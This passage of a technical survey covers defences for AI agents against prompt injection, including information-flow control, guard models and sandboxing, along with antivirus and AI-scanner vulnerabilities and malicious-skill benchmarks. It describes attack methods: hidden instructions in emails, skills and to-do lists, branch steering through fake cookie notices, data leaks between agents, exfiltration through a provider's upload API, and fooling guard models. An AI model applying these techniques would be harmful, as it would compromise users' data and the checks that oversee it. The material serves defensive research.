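An agent that has read one stranger's email can therefore do little else. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data in variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to Dan, and the agent does so without reading the email, the decision keeps the label T and the trusted-action rule allows it. The agent may open a variable when it needs to, but its later decisions are then labeled U.

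### Security and completed work on AgentDojo

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tests FIDES with GPT-4o. Without fixed rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open a variable and act on what it read. With the rules, no attack succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers judged to be blocked or harmless.

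The rules also stopped a lot of legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost work in all but the travel tasks, where the rules rarely interfered and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

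The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were sure to be right for those attacks. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are correct, but not how often a company would label its own data correctly.

It is harder to say how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the competing system completed 59. The adapter may explain part of the difference. However, Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences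 and lost the most ordinary work on four of five models. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

The same work describes a newer agent, RANDORI, whose enforcement code has computer-checked security proofs. On the banking tasks, RANDORI resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off.

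*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on each tool call, and compares it with simpler defences. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Repeating the user's request to the model reduced this to 31.9% with almost no downside. Removing tools that a task did not seem to need reduced it to 11.8%, but the agent completed 20.8 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. With NOMOS, the agent completed 8.3 points fewer. NOMOS is meant for systems that cannot tolerate any successful injection.

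### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence to offer strong guarantees, but he was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Benchmarks make this work look easier than it is. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that the policies for CaMeL and Progent, a similar system, were written for each agent using the benchmark's full specification, including every tool and the structure of the data. A company that adds new tools every month has no such fixed specification.

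A model can write the rules instead, but it then has some say over permissions. Progent has a model generate rules from the user's request and, as *CapLite* (2026) describes, update them after each successful tool call. In revised tests by Progent's developers, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Of the attacks that Ma and colleagues optimised, 7.7% succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. If an update depends on what a tool returned, untrusted text can influence what the rules allow next. It is safer for a model to draft the rules before deployment and a person to review them.

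*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks every path through a CaMeL plan before the plan runs. Suppose a company's policy requires the incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and has the model repair the plan. The check depends on the policy being right, and it cannot supply missing rules.

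When fixed rules block an action, a person often has to decide whether to allow it. This weakens the case for fixed rules, because people approve too readily, as Anthropic's testers did. A system that sends every doubtful action to a tired user may be less safe than one that lets a model decide.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that rules can reduce the number of approvals. Many agents ask for approval before every consequential action, but an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the rules so it can look for a plan that satisfies them. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

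PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted). If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if a user endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction, that instruction becomes trusted too.

### Decisions that depend on untrusted text

Some requests leave the choice of action to a document, such as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list or follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL's planner cannot write a complete plan for such a request because it is not allowed to read the document. The FIDES paper reports that the right steps depend on the data the agent reads in about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but in only 5% of its workspace tasks.

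FIDES can handle some of these cases with typed outputs. To find out whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs only a yes or no from the quarantined model. It can then create the calendar event without reading the email. This does not work for a to-do list whose possible contents nobody can specify in advance.

Such requests are also the most dangerous for an agent without fixed rules. Ma and colleagues found that 87.5% of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent when the user left the action open, compared with at most 64% for more specific requests. PIGuard let through 54% of optimised attacks on open requests and 17% on fully specified ones. An attacker can write the injection as one more item on the list, so it no longer looks out of place. Progent and two other systems that limit an agent's actions kept the attack success rate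 at 11% or below for every kind of request. But Progent and one of the others often did so by allowing only tools that read data, so the agent did not complete the user's list either.

Fixed rules are harder still to write for agents that control a computer through its screen. A rule can require a trusted recipient for an email, but the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL's planner write a plan that covered everything the screen might show. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

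### False content in permitted actions

Fixed rules can stop an agent from sending a summary to the wrong person, but they do not check whether the summary is true. In FIDES, a hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent will send it to the right recipient. A stricter rule could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent could never forward anything based on outside mail.

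False content can also determine which part of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They call this attack, which adds no steps to the plan, branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but attackers can target those checks too.

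The harm a false value can do depends on what the rules require of that value. When an invoice arrives by email, a rule can require that the supplier's account number come from the company's own records, so a false number in the email has no effect. A rule like this cannot establish that the supplier did the work, so a person or another source of evidence has to confirm it.

### Gaps in enforcement

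Fixed rules protect only the data the system tracks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

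Peters-Gill and colleagues had turned off CaMeL's policies, and a rule about recipients might have blocked that email. Across their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded once the agents passed untrusted data through its own channel. The gap rarely appeared in these tests, but a designer who secures each agent and assumes the whole system is therefore secure would miss it.

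*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a subtler gap in CaMeL. Suppose a plan changes a public variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and public, so anyone who sees its old value learns that the balance is high. Outsiders cannot write the plan, so an attacker could exploit this only if the plan happened to contain this pattern. FIDES similarly does not prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, adds that data flows that are each permitted may still be harmful in combination.

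Unlike a classifier's blind spots, a gap of this kind stays closed after a programmer fixes it, whatever words the next attacker uses.

### What guard models can still do

The FIDES paper says that a system might relabel a document from U (untrusted) to T (trusted) after a prompt injection classifier has passed it, but warns against relying too much on such detectors. Under the strict view, a system must not do this, because it turns the classifier's verdict into a permission. An attacker who found wording that the classifier missed would get the document treated as trusted.

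A join can keep the guard's verdict from raising a document's trust. If the document has the integrity label i, and the verdict g is T for "nothing found" or U for "suspicious", the system can set the new label to i ⊔ g. A verdict of T leaves the label unchanged, and a verdict of U can only lower trust. For example, an email from a colleague would normally be trusted, but if the guard suspects that someone has taken over the colleague's account, the email becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer make a payment based on it.

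Most outside content is already untrusted, so a guard model's suspicious verdict is useful only if it triggers another action, such as holding a message, attaching a warning or marking which of several approval requests a person should read carefully. Google's User Alignment Critic could likewise keep its veto, but its approval would not override a rule. Guard models are most useful against false content, which the rules do not check for.

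David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one early. A guard model can monitor the record of refused actions for repeated failures and alert a person, without any power to reverse the refusals.

A suspicious verdict on the emailed invoice could let the enforcer move that one message to quarantine, where an employee can restore it. A clean verdict would leave it in the inbox and would not authorise a payment. An attacker could still force false alarms, so the company would need to limit how much mail the guard can hold and have someone check the quarantine.

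## Whether a sandbox is enough: evidence from antivirus and AI scanners

Even if a guard can only return a verdict, a flaw in its code may let an attacker run commands with every permission the operating system gives the guard's process. A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or hardware, that limits what the process can read, write or contact.

Antivirus software has a long public record of these flaws because it constantly opens hostile files, often with the highest privileges on the machine. The record supports sandboxing the part of a guard that reads files. But in 2026 a series of attacks on Microsoft's antivirus misused the authority of its privileged part, which a sandbox around the file reader does not protect.

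### The 2017 flaw in Microsoft's antivirus engine

In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found one in the engine behind Windows Defender. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) describes the flaw, CVE-2017-0290. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

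The engine included an interpreter called NScript, which evaluated anything that looked like JavaScript. It ran as SYSTEM, the most powerful account on a Windows machine, without a sandbox. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, NScript could treat one type of data as another, and an attacker could exploit that flaw with a malicious file to run their own code. The attacker could then install programs, delete data or create new accounts.

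Defender's real-time protection intercepted all file activity, so it would scan a hostile email attachment when the message arrived, even if the victim opened nothing. An attacker could also deliver the file through a website or upload it to a server that scanned its users' files. Microsoft released a fix on 8 May, two days after the discovery, and automatic updates were due to install it within another 48 hours.

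An interpreter needs only the script, some memory and processor time to assess it. NScript had access to the rest of the machine because of the process it ran in.

Later that year the security company Trail of Bits showed that the engine could work without that access. *Microsoft didn’t sandbox Windows Defender, so I did* describes the company's prototype, which has two processes. The parent opens the file and starts a child inside an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox that denies a program most resources unless someone grants them. The child receives two handles, which are references to things already open, much like the tickets that Hardy proposed. One handle is for the file and the other is for talking to the parent. The child loads Microsoft's engine and scans the file.

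The engine at first failed to start in the sandbox because of the Windows version that the prototype reported, not because of missing permissions, as the developer had suspected. Once the prototype reported an older version, the engine scanned a sample of the WannaCry ransomware from inside the sandbox. The prototype scanned files on request and did not have to monitor a whole computer or repair infected files, which are the harder tasks for an antivirus program.

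### How Microsoft split Defender in 2018

In October 2018 Microsoft released its own sandbox for Defender. Microsoft said its engineers separated the parts of the program that needed full privileges from those that didn't. They moved the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and unpacking archives, to a low-privilege "content process" in an AppContainer. The original process kept its privileges.

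The engineers had to settle how the two processes would work together.

- **File contents.** The content process asks for the data it needs instead of receiving the whole file. This saves time, because a scanner often needs only part of a file. Microsoft decided against passing handles, as Trail of Bits had done, because in many cases, including real-time scanning, the only available handle would have given the sandbox significant privileges.
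- **Detection data.** Both processes need the signatures and the instructions for removing malware. Most of this data sits in shared memory that neither process can change while running. That avoids keeping two copies, and it also means that a hijacked content process can't delete a signature from the shared data.
- **New scans.** The content process must not start scans. Microsoft was concerned about processes waiting for each other or creating bottlenecks. The same rule also limits what a hijacked content process can make the privileged one do.
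- **Clean-up.** The privileged process repairs infected files.

Microsoft said it made the last choice for security. Disinfection tries to restore an infected program to its original state, which requires the power to rewrite programs. If the content process had that power, an attacker who hijacked it could alter a program in unexpected ways.

Microsoft also blocked the content process from making a large group of Windows system calls (requests to the operating system's core) and from loading unsigned code. It planned to use several content processes, assign work to them at random and replace them often. Frequent replacement would give a hostile file less time to interfere with later scans.

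The design follows the same logic as OpenSSH's privilege separation. A hijacked content process can still report that an infected file is clean. It can also request data, so the privileged process should supply only the file under inspection.

### Whether the sandbox is on by default

The sandbox was off by default when Microsoft introduced it (The Hacker News, 2018). Microsoft was gradually turning it on for people who test early versions of Windows, and expected to make it more widely available.

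There is no good evidence that the Microsoft Defender sandbox is now on by default. In its current documentation, Microsoft still tells administrators to set a variable by hand and restart the machine, and does not mention any version of Windows that does this automatically. With the sandbox off, the privileged process scans the content itself, as it did in 2017. Administrators can check whether the sandbox is running by looking for a process named MsMpEngCP.exe.

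The setting still matters because flaws of the kind seen in 2017 keep appearing. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists a memory error in Defender's engine that let an outsider run code over a network. Microsoft published it in May 2026 as CVE-2026-45584, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of attacks using it then. Action1's *CVE-2026-55012* describes another memory error in the same engine, which a victim triggers by interacting with malicious content. Microsoft has fixed both. The sandbox should contain flaws like these when they occur in the content process, but neither record specifies which process runs the faulty code.

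### Defender as a confused deputy

Starting in April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a series of attacks on Windows during a dispute with Microsoft. Several caused Defender to misuse its SYSTEM privileges without hijacking its file parser. These attacks gave full control of the machine to an attacker who had an ordinary account on it or could otherwise run a program there.

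RoguePlanet is the clearest example. According to *The security tool became the attack* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, the flaw was in how Defender cleans up suspicious files. An attacker could exploit a timing weakness to make Defender overwrite a trusted Windows file with malicious code. The attacker didn't have permission to change that file, but Defender had it, just as Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the billing records.

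Microsoft (2026) classifies RoguePlanet as "link following". On Windows, a file path can redirect to another location. If a privileged program checks a path and then uses it, an attacker may be able to redirect the path in between, so that the program changes a different file from the one it checked.

BlueHammer and RedSun came earlier. Microsoft (2026) attributes BlueHammer to access controls that were not specific enough. BeyondMachines, a security news site, places this flaw in the clean-up code too, but Microsoft does not identify the component in its advisory. Microsoft (2026) describes RedSun as another link-following flaw, and exploiting it led Defender to run a program the attacker had planted. In August the researcher released ShieldBreak, which Microsoft (2026) attributes to improper access control.

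| Flaw | Number | Microsoft's fix | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | CVE-2026-33825 | April 2026 | Yes |
| RedSun | CVE-2026-41091 | May 2026 | Yes |
| RoguePlanet | CVE-2026-50656 | 8 July 2026 | None reported by July |
| ShieldBreak | CVE-2026-69414 | 3 September 2026 | None listed by Microsoft |

Microsoft's advisory for BlueHammer lists no attacks, but NVD records that CISA added the flaw to the US government's list of exploited flaws on 22 April. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Defender ‘RoguePlanet’ Vulnerability* also includes BlueHammer among the flaws attackers used. Some early reports, including the one from Texas, gave RoguePlanet the number CVE-2026-47281, which GCVE (2026) assigns to a flaw in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

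Turning on the sandbox would not have fixed a flaw in the clean-up step, because Microsoft deliberately kept that step outside it. Microsoft's reason still holds, since a hijacked file parser should not be able to rewrite programs. But the privileged process also needs its own defenses against people who influence where it writes.

### Why the fixes did not hold

ShieldBreak got around the RoguePlanet fix by reaching the same result with a different method, according to Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft’s patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026). Days after Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak, the researcher released ShieldCrash, which got around that fix.

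Хакер's *Появился новый 0-day-эксплоит ShieldCrash для повышения привилегий через Microsoft Defender* (2026), a Russian report, reports the researcher's explanation that Microsoft made several changes but missed one place. The published version of ShieldCrash could read any file as SYSTEM but not write files. The researcher believes an attacker could develop it further to take full control of the machine. In late September, TecnoAndroid's *Windows Defender* still listed ShieldCrash as unfixed, though its list of fixed flaws also left out BlueHammer and RedSun.

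In SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026), Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the security company SOCRadar, argues that repeated bypasses point to a need for redesign rather than another narrow patch. Hardy similarly objected to a list of forbidden file names because someone would always have to add the next name.

SignDrop, another attack released by the same researcher, also supports Seker's view. It starts from a different Defender function, so a better clean-up step alone would not have prevented it. UA.News' *Researcher releases SignDrop for privilege escalation in Windows*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, describes how the attack uses Defender's processing of signature updates and a Windows logging service to create a file with Defender's authority. The attacker may then gain access to that file. The attack appears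 to work on few machines. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst who reproduced it, found only one suitable machine among the many he tested.

The problem extends beyond Microsoft. The same researcher released attacks on security products from Kaspersky, Avast and CrowdStrike. By 10 September, Kaspersky and Avast had fixed their products, and CrowdStrike was investigating.

Some attacks did not need Defender's authority. UnDefend and a later tool, BigDiskBuster, stop Defender from updating, which leaves it with old signatures. An ordinary user could run UnDefend. A guard that depends on updates should therefore report how long ago it last updated to a system that local users cannot control.

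### What an enforcer should check when it acts

The Defender cases suggest that an enforcer should check each target against the requester's authority at the moment it acts. An earlier check is not enough if the requester can change the target afterwards.

The requester is whoever influenced the action. If Ana's folder contains an infected file, Ana or a program running under her account may have chosen the file's name, its location and any links along the path. An enforcer that writes a repaired copy back to that path should be able to write only where Ana can. It then couldn't replace a Windows system file, even if someone redirected the path.

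If the enforcer used only Ana's authority, it might be unable to delete an infected file, because malware may have removed her right to delete it or reached a folder she cannot change. The enforcer therefore needs its own authority for some deletions. It can use that authority to remove the exact file that the guard judged and the requester's authority to write anything back, a choice that Tymshare's compiler could not make between its two authorities.

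To remove the right file, the enforcer should open it once and use the resulting handle both to confirm that it is the file the guard judged and to remove it. The handle keeps referring to the same file even if someone redirects the path. The enforcer can also compare a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with the hash of what the guard scanned. It must then prevent changes to the file between that comparison and the removal.

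An AI agent's guard needs the same precautions. If someone edits a shared document after a tool-output classifier has passed it, and the agent then downloads it again, the agent reads text that no guard has checked. The system should give the agent the copy that the guard judged, or attach the verdict to a hash of that copy and check the hash just before the agent reads the text. For an emailed invoice, the enforcer should confirm that the message belongs to the mailbox under inspection before moving it to quarantine. Otherwise a hijacked guard could get somebody else's message quarantined by returning its number.

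### Software flaws in AI scanners and guard frameworks

AI security tools also have ordinary software flaws. An attacker can exploit these without manipulating the model, so a model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't protect against them.

The 0DIN AI Scanner, an open-source tool from Mozilla's AI security team, tests language models for weaknesses. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* describes CVE-2026-41512, a flaw in the scanner with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. It let any logged-in user run commands inside the application's container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine. Version 1.4.1 fixed the flaw, which affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.4.0. The article mentions reports of real attacks but gives no details.

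An attacker could do serious harm without escaping the container, because the application had access to database passwords, encryption keys and private API keys. One customer might also have been able to read another's data on the same installation. A container protects the rest of the machine from the program inside it, but not the secrets that the program can read.

In 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer reported a different kind of flaw, CVE-2024-45858, in Guardrails AI, an open-source framework for checking what language models receive and produce. Developers could describe their checks in a specification file, and the framework ran some of the text in that file as Python code. If a developer loaded a file from an attacker, the attacker's code ran with the developer's permissions.

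The attacker in this case had to supply the guard's configuration rather than the text it inspects. This makes the attack harder, but developers do copy configuration files from public projects. In tests on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI reviewers that loaded instruction files from a stranger's pull request. A guard's policy should come from a trusted location, and the software that loads it should treat it as data.

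### An analysis tool that ran beside secrets at CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a service that reviews proposed code changes with a language model. It also runs conventional analysis tools on the code and gives their results to the model. Kudelski Security's *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025) explains how one of these tools, Rubocop, exposed the company's secrets.

Rubocop checks Ruby code and can load extensions that a project specifies. The researchers made Rubocop run their code on CodeRabbit's production server by submitting a pull request to their own project. The server's environment held API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, database credentials and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub application. With the GitHub key, an attacker could have read and changed code in about a million repositories whose owners had installed CodeRabbit.

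| | What Rubocop needed | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One copy of the proposed code | The production server's files |
| Secrets | None | Keys for GitHub, AI providers and databases |
| Changes | A list of findings | Code in about a million repositories |

Kudelski reported the flaw in January 2025. CodeRabbit disabled Rubocop within hours, replaced its secrets and later moved the tool into a sandbox. The company said it already had a sandbox for such tools, but Rubocop had been running outside it. Since one exception was enough to defeat this protection, a safer default is for the service to refuse to start any tool outside the sandbox, so that a missing setting causes a visible failure.

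The sandbox would not have been enough if CodeRabbit had passed the same secrets into it. Programs often inherit environment variables from the program that starts them, and these settings frequently include keys. A service should start each analysis tool with an empty environment and add only what that tool needs.

### Isolation methods and what they cost

Sandboxes differ in how much of the operating system a hijacked program can still attack. Four sandboxing methods are common on servers, and designers often combine them.

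- A restricted process runs under its own account with few permissions. It still uses the machine's main kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker escape.
- A system-call filter restricts which requests the process can make to the kernel. Linux provides one called seccomp. A decoder that has already received its file can work with a short list of calls, which leaves less of the kernel open to attack.
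- gVisor, developed by Google, places a second kernel between the program and the main one. This second kernel is an ordinary process that handles most requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the main kernel.
- A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. To escape, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the hardware.

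Researchers have measured the overhead with different programs on different machines, so the figures below show the kind of overhead involved and are not a ranking.

| Method | Example | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | OpenSSH | A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775 |
| System-call filter | seccomp | Full applications took about 14% longer, and small test programs 25% longer |
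| Second kernel | gVisor | Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long, and opening and closing some files 216 times as long |
| microVM | Firecracker | About 125 milliseconds to start and a few megabytes of extra memory |

The seccomp figures come from *Draco* (2020) by Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, who used detailed filters that checked the arguments of system calls as well as their names. Simpler filters add less overhead. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured gVisor in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019). gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the largest figure probably overstates its current overhead. The Firecracker figures come from *Firecracker* (2020), a paper by the system's developers at Amazon.

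Slow file access matters less for a guard than for a database, because a decoder may open one document and then spend most of its time computing. Start-up time matters more if every document gets a fresh sandbox, which keeps one hostile file from interfering with the next. At 0.125 seconds per microVM, starting one for each of 100,000 emails a day would take 12,500 seconds in total, or about three and a half hours. Several machines can share that work, and a service can start microVMs before the mail arrives. If classifying an email takes a second, starting a microVM first adds only about an eighth to the wait.

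This overhead is low enough that speed is rarely a good reason to leave a decoder unprotected. A restricted process with a system-call filter is a reasonable minimum for extracting text from common file types. A microVM is better when the guard runs the files it inspects, as Wu and colleagues' approver did with scripts, because hostile code can then use anything the sandbox allows.

None of the four methods determines what should be inside the sandbox. A microVM with an internet connection and a database password can still send the database to an attacker. The designer has to withhold the password and block egress separately.

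### When the model runs on a shared GPU

Large guard models usually run on GPUs, which are harder to isolate because a process that uses one has to communicate with a large, complicated driver. gVisor forwards many of the process's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, and its documentation warns that operators must keep that driver updated whether or not they use gVisor.

In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects sandboxed containers to the host's GPUs. A hostile container could escape through the toolkit and take full control of the host, including other customers' data and models on a shared machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw.

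Data can also leak between programs that share a GPU, even if neither escapes its sandbox. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of Trail of Bits found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a type of fast memory between programs. On one AMD card, a second program could recover about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question a language model answered, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The NVIDIA cards they tested did not have this flaw. If a guard reads private mail, such a leak could expose the mail to another program without affecting the guard's verdicts.

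A designer can reduce these risks by running the decoder in a sandbox with no GPU access. The decoder opens the attachment there and passes plain text to a separate model server. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the PDF reader then cannot reach the GPU driver. The model server still receives hostile text, but text needs much less parsing than a PDF or an archive. The server should have no access to the mailbox, and it should not share a GPU with programs from less trusted users unless the hardware separates their memory.

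The model server can also have flaws. In August 2025, Wiz reported a chain of them in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used model server, that could let an outsider take over the server without logging in. Only the decoder and the component that receives verdicts should be able to connect to the model server.

### When the model is behind an outside API

A company that uses another firm's model through an API does not have to isolate the model itself. If a document exploits a flaw in the model server, the attacker reaches the provider's machines instead of the company's. However, the guard then needs outbound network access and an API key, and the provider receives a copy of every document the guard checks.

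A sandbox that allows connections only to the provider's address can still leak data. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker who had misled Claude could send a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which accepts uploads from any customer with a valid key, and the network filter did not check which account the files went to.

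The separate service that holds the company's key can close this gap. It should be the only component allowed to contact the provider, and it should discard any key already in a request and attach the company's own. It should also accept only requests that send text for classification and return a verdict. A hijacked decoder then couldn't use file uploads, web searches or other features of the provider's API.

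When customers share a provider, response times can leak information about their prompts. Many providers save part of the work on a prompt to answer faster when the same opening text appears again. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified seven providers that shared this saved work between customers. An outsider could send a guess at another customer's text and learn from a fast reply that someone else had recently sent it. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them. A company can reduce the remaining risk by choosing a provider that keeps each customer's saved work separate, and by removing private details that the guard doesn't need before the text leaves its network.

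## Scanning with models or with signatures

A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after hijacking a guard, but it doesn't make the guard's verdicts more accurate. Accuracy depends partly on whether the guard matches stored patterns or has a model judge the content. This choice also affects the guard's permissions, because the two methods have different weaknesses and a guard model often runs on another company's servers.

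### One suspicious file, scanned twice

Suppose someone offers a company's AI agent a skill for processing invoices. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. The invoice skill tells the agent to install a "helper" program from an unfamiliar website before opening any invoice, and that program steals passwords.

A signature scanner begins by decoding the package. It identifies the type of each file and unpacks any archives. It can then look up each file's hash in a list of known malware and search the contents for patterns. Many scanners use patterns written in YARA, a language that combines text, byte strings and regular expressions with logical conditions. An illustrative rule for this skill might read:

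```
rule Fake_Invoice_Helper
{
    strings:
        $name = "invoice-helper-agent" nocase
        $site = "downloads.example.com"
    condition:
        $name and $site
}
```

The rule matches any file that contains both the helper's name, in upper or lower case, and the website's address. The scanner then reports the rule's name. If the attacker changes either string, the rule no longer matches.

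A guard model also needs a decoder, because it can't read text inside an archive. Software then splits the text into tokens, and a classifier computes a raw score for each possible label. With two labels, the probability that the skill is malicious is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − m)),

where m is the raw score for "malicious" and b is the raw score for "benign". If m is 1.2 and b is −0.8, p is 0.88. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 would block the skill, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 returns a label and a probability in this way, according to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai. That model looks for attempts to manipulate another model, so it might not object to an instruction to install a program.

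Other guard models write their label as text. A developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether the skill is malicious, and the model may detect that processing invoices doesn't require a program from an unknown website. Renaming the helper would not hide that mismatch. But many legitimate skills also install programs, so the model has to assess whether the skill's purpose justifies the request.

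### What an attacker can exploit, and what each part needs

The decoder is the most exposed part of a signature scanner, as the flaws in Defender's engine showed. The matching step is harder to manipulate because text in a file can't change the rules. An attacker can still avoid the patterns, or plant matching content in somebody else's file to get it blocked.

A guard model's decoder exposes it to the same attacks, and an attacker can also exploit how the model interprets the text. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports that an attacker could make each of five downloadable guard models clear at least 93% of the harmful items it had flagged.

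| Part | What it needs | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, for either method | One file, memory and processor time, in an isolated process | Network access and secrets |
| Pattern matcher | The decoded content and a read-only copy of the signatures | Network access and secrets |
| Guard model on the company's machines | The decoded text, the policy and the model | Egress and secrets |
| Guard model at another company | The same text and policy, and egress to that provider | The API key, which a separate service can hold |

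None of these parts needs write access to the file, because the enforcer carries out the verdict.

Signature scanning can disclose content to another company, just as a hosted guard model does. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, shares submissions with the security community. A company that handles private documents can send a file's hash instead of the file, which reveals much less but works only if somebody has already submitted the same file.

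### The same skills, scanned by both methods

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of scanner on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sites. A model generated most of the others, and the researchers kept only those whose attack worked when an agent used the skill in a sandbox.

| Scanner | Method | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
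|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules and a model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 71.3% | 13.7% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Fixed rules and a model | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Cisco's and Sentry's scanners give the clearest comparison because each can run with or without a model. In both, the model caught most of the attacks that the rules missed but also flagged many more harmless skills. Guo and colleagues explain that the same step, such as running a command or asking for a password, can be normal in one skill and an attack in another.

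The model helped Cisco's scanner most with attacks written entirely as instructions to the agent. The rules alone caught 18.7% of them, and the rules and model together caught 83.1%. That result may overstate how much the model helps, because GPT-5.4-mini, the model used in both Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard, also judged whether these attacks had worked.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from public sites. It caught 87.9% of them, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.0%. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of these skills, most of which delivered malware in similar ways. VirusTotal caught 99% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly. Signatures therefore work well against a campaign that reuses the same files but poorly against an attack that leaves no familiar file. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of attacks hidden in ordinary tasks,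 VirusTotal flagged none of 91 malicious skills.

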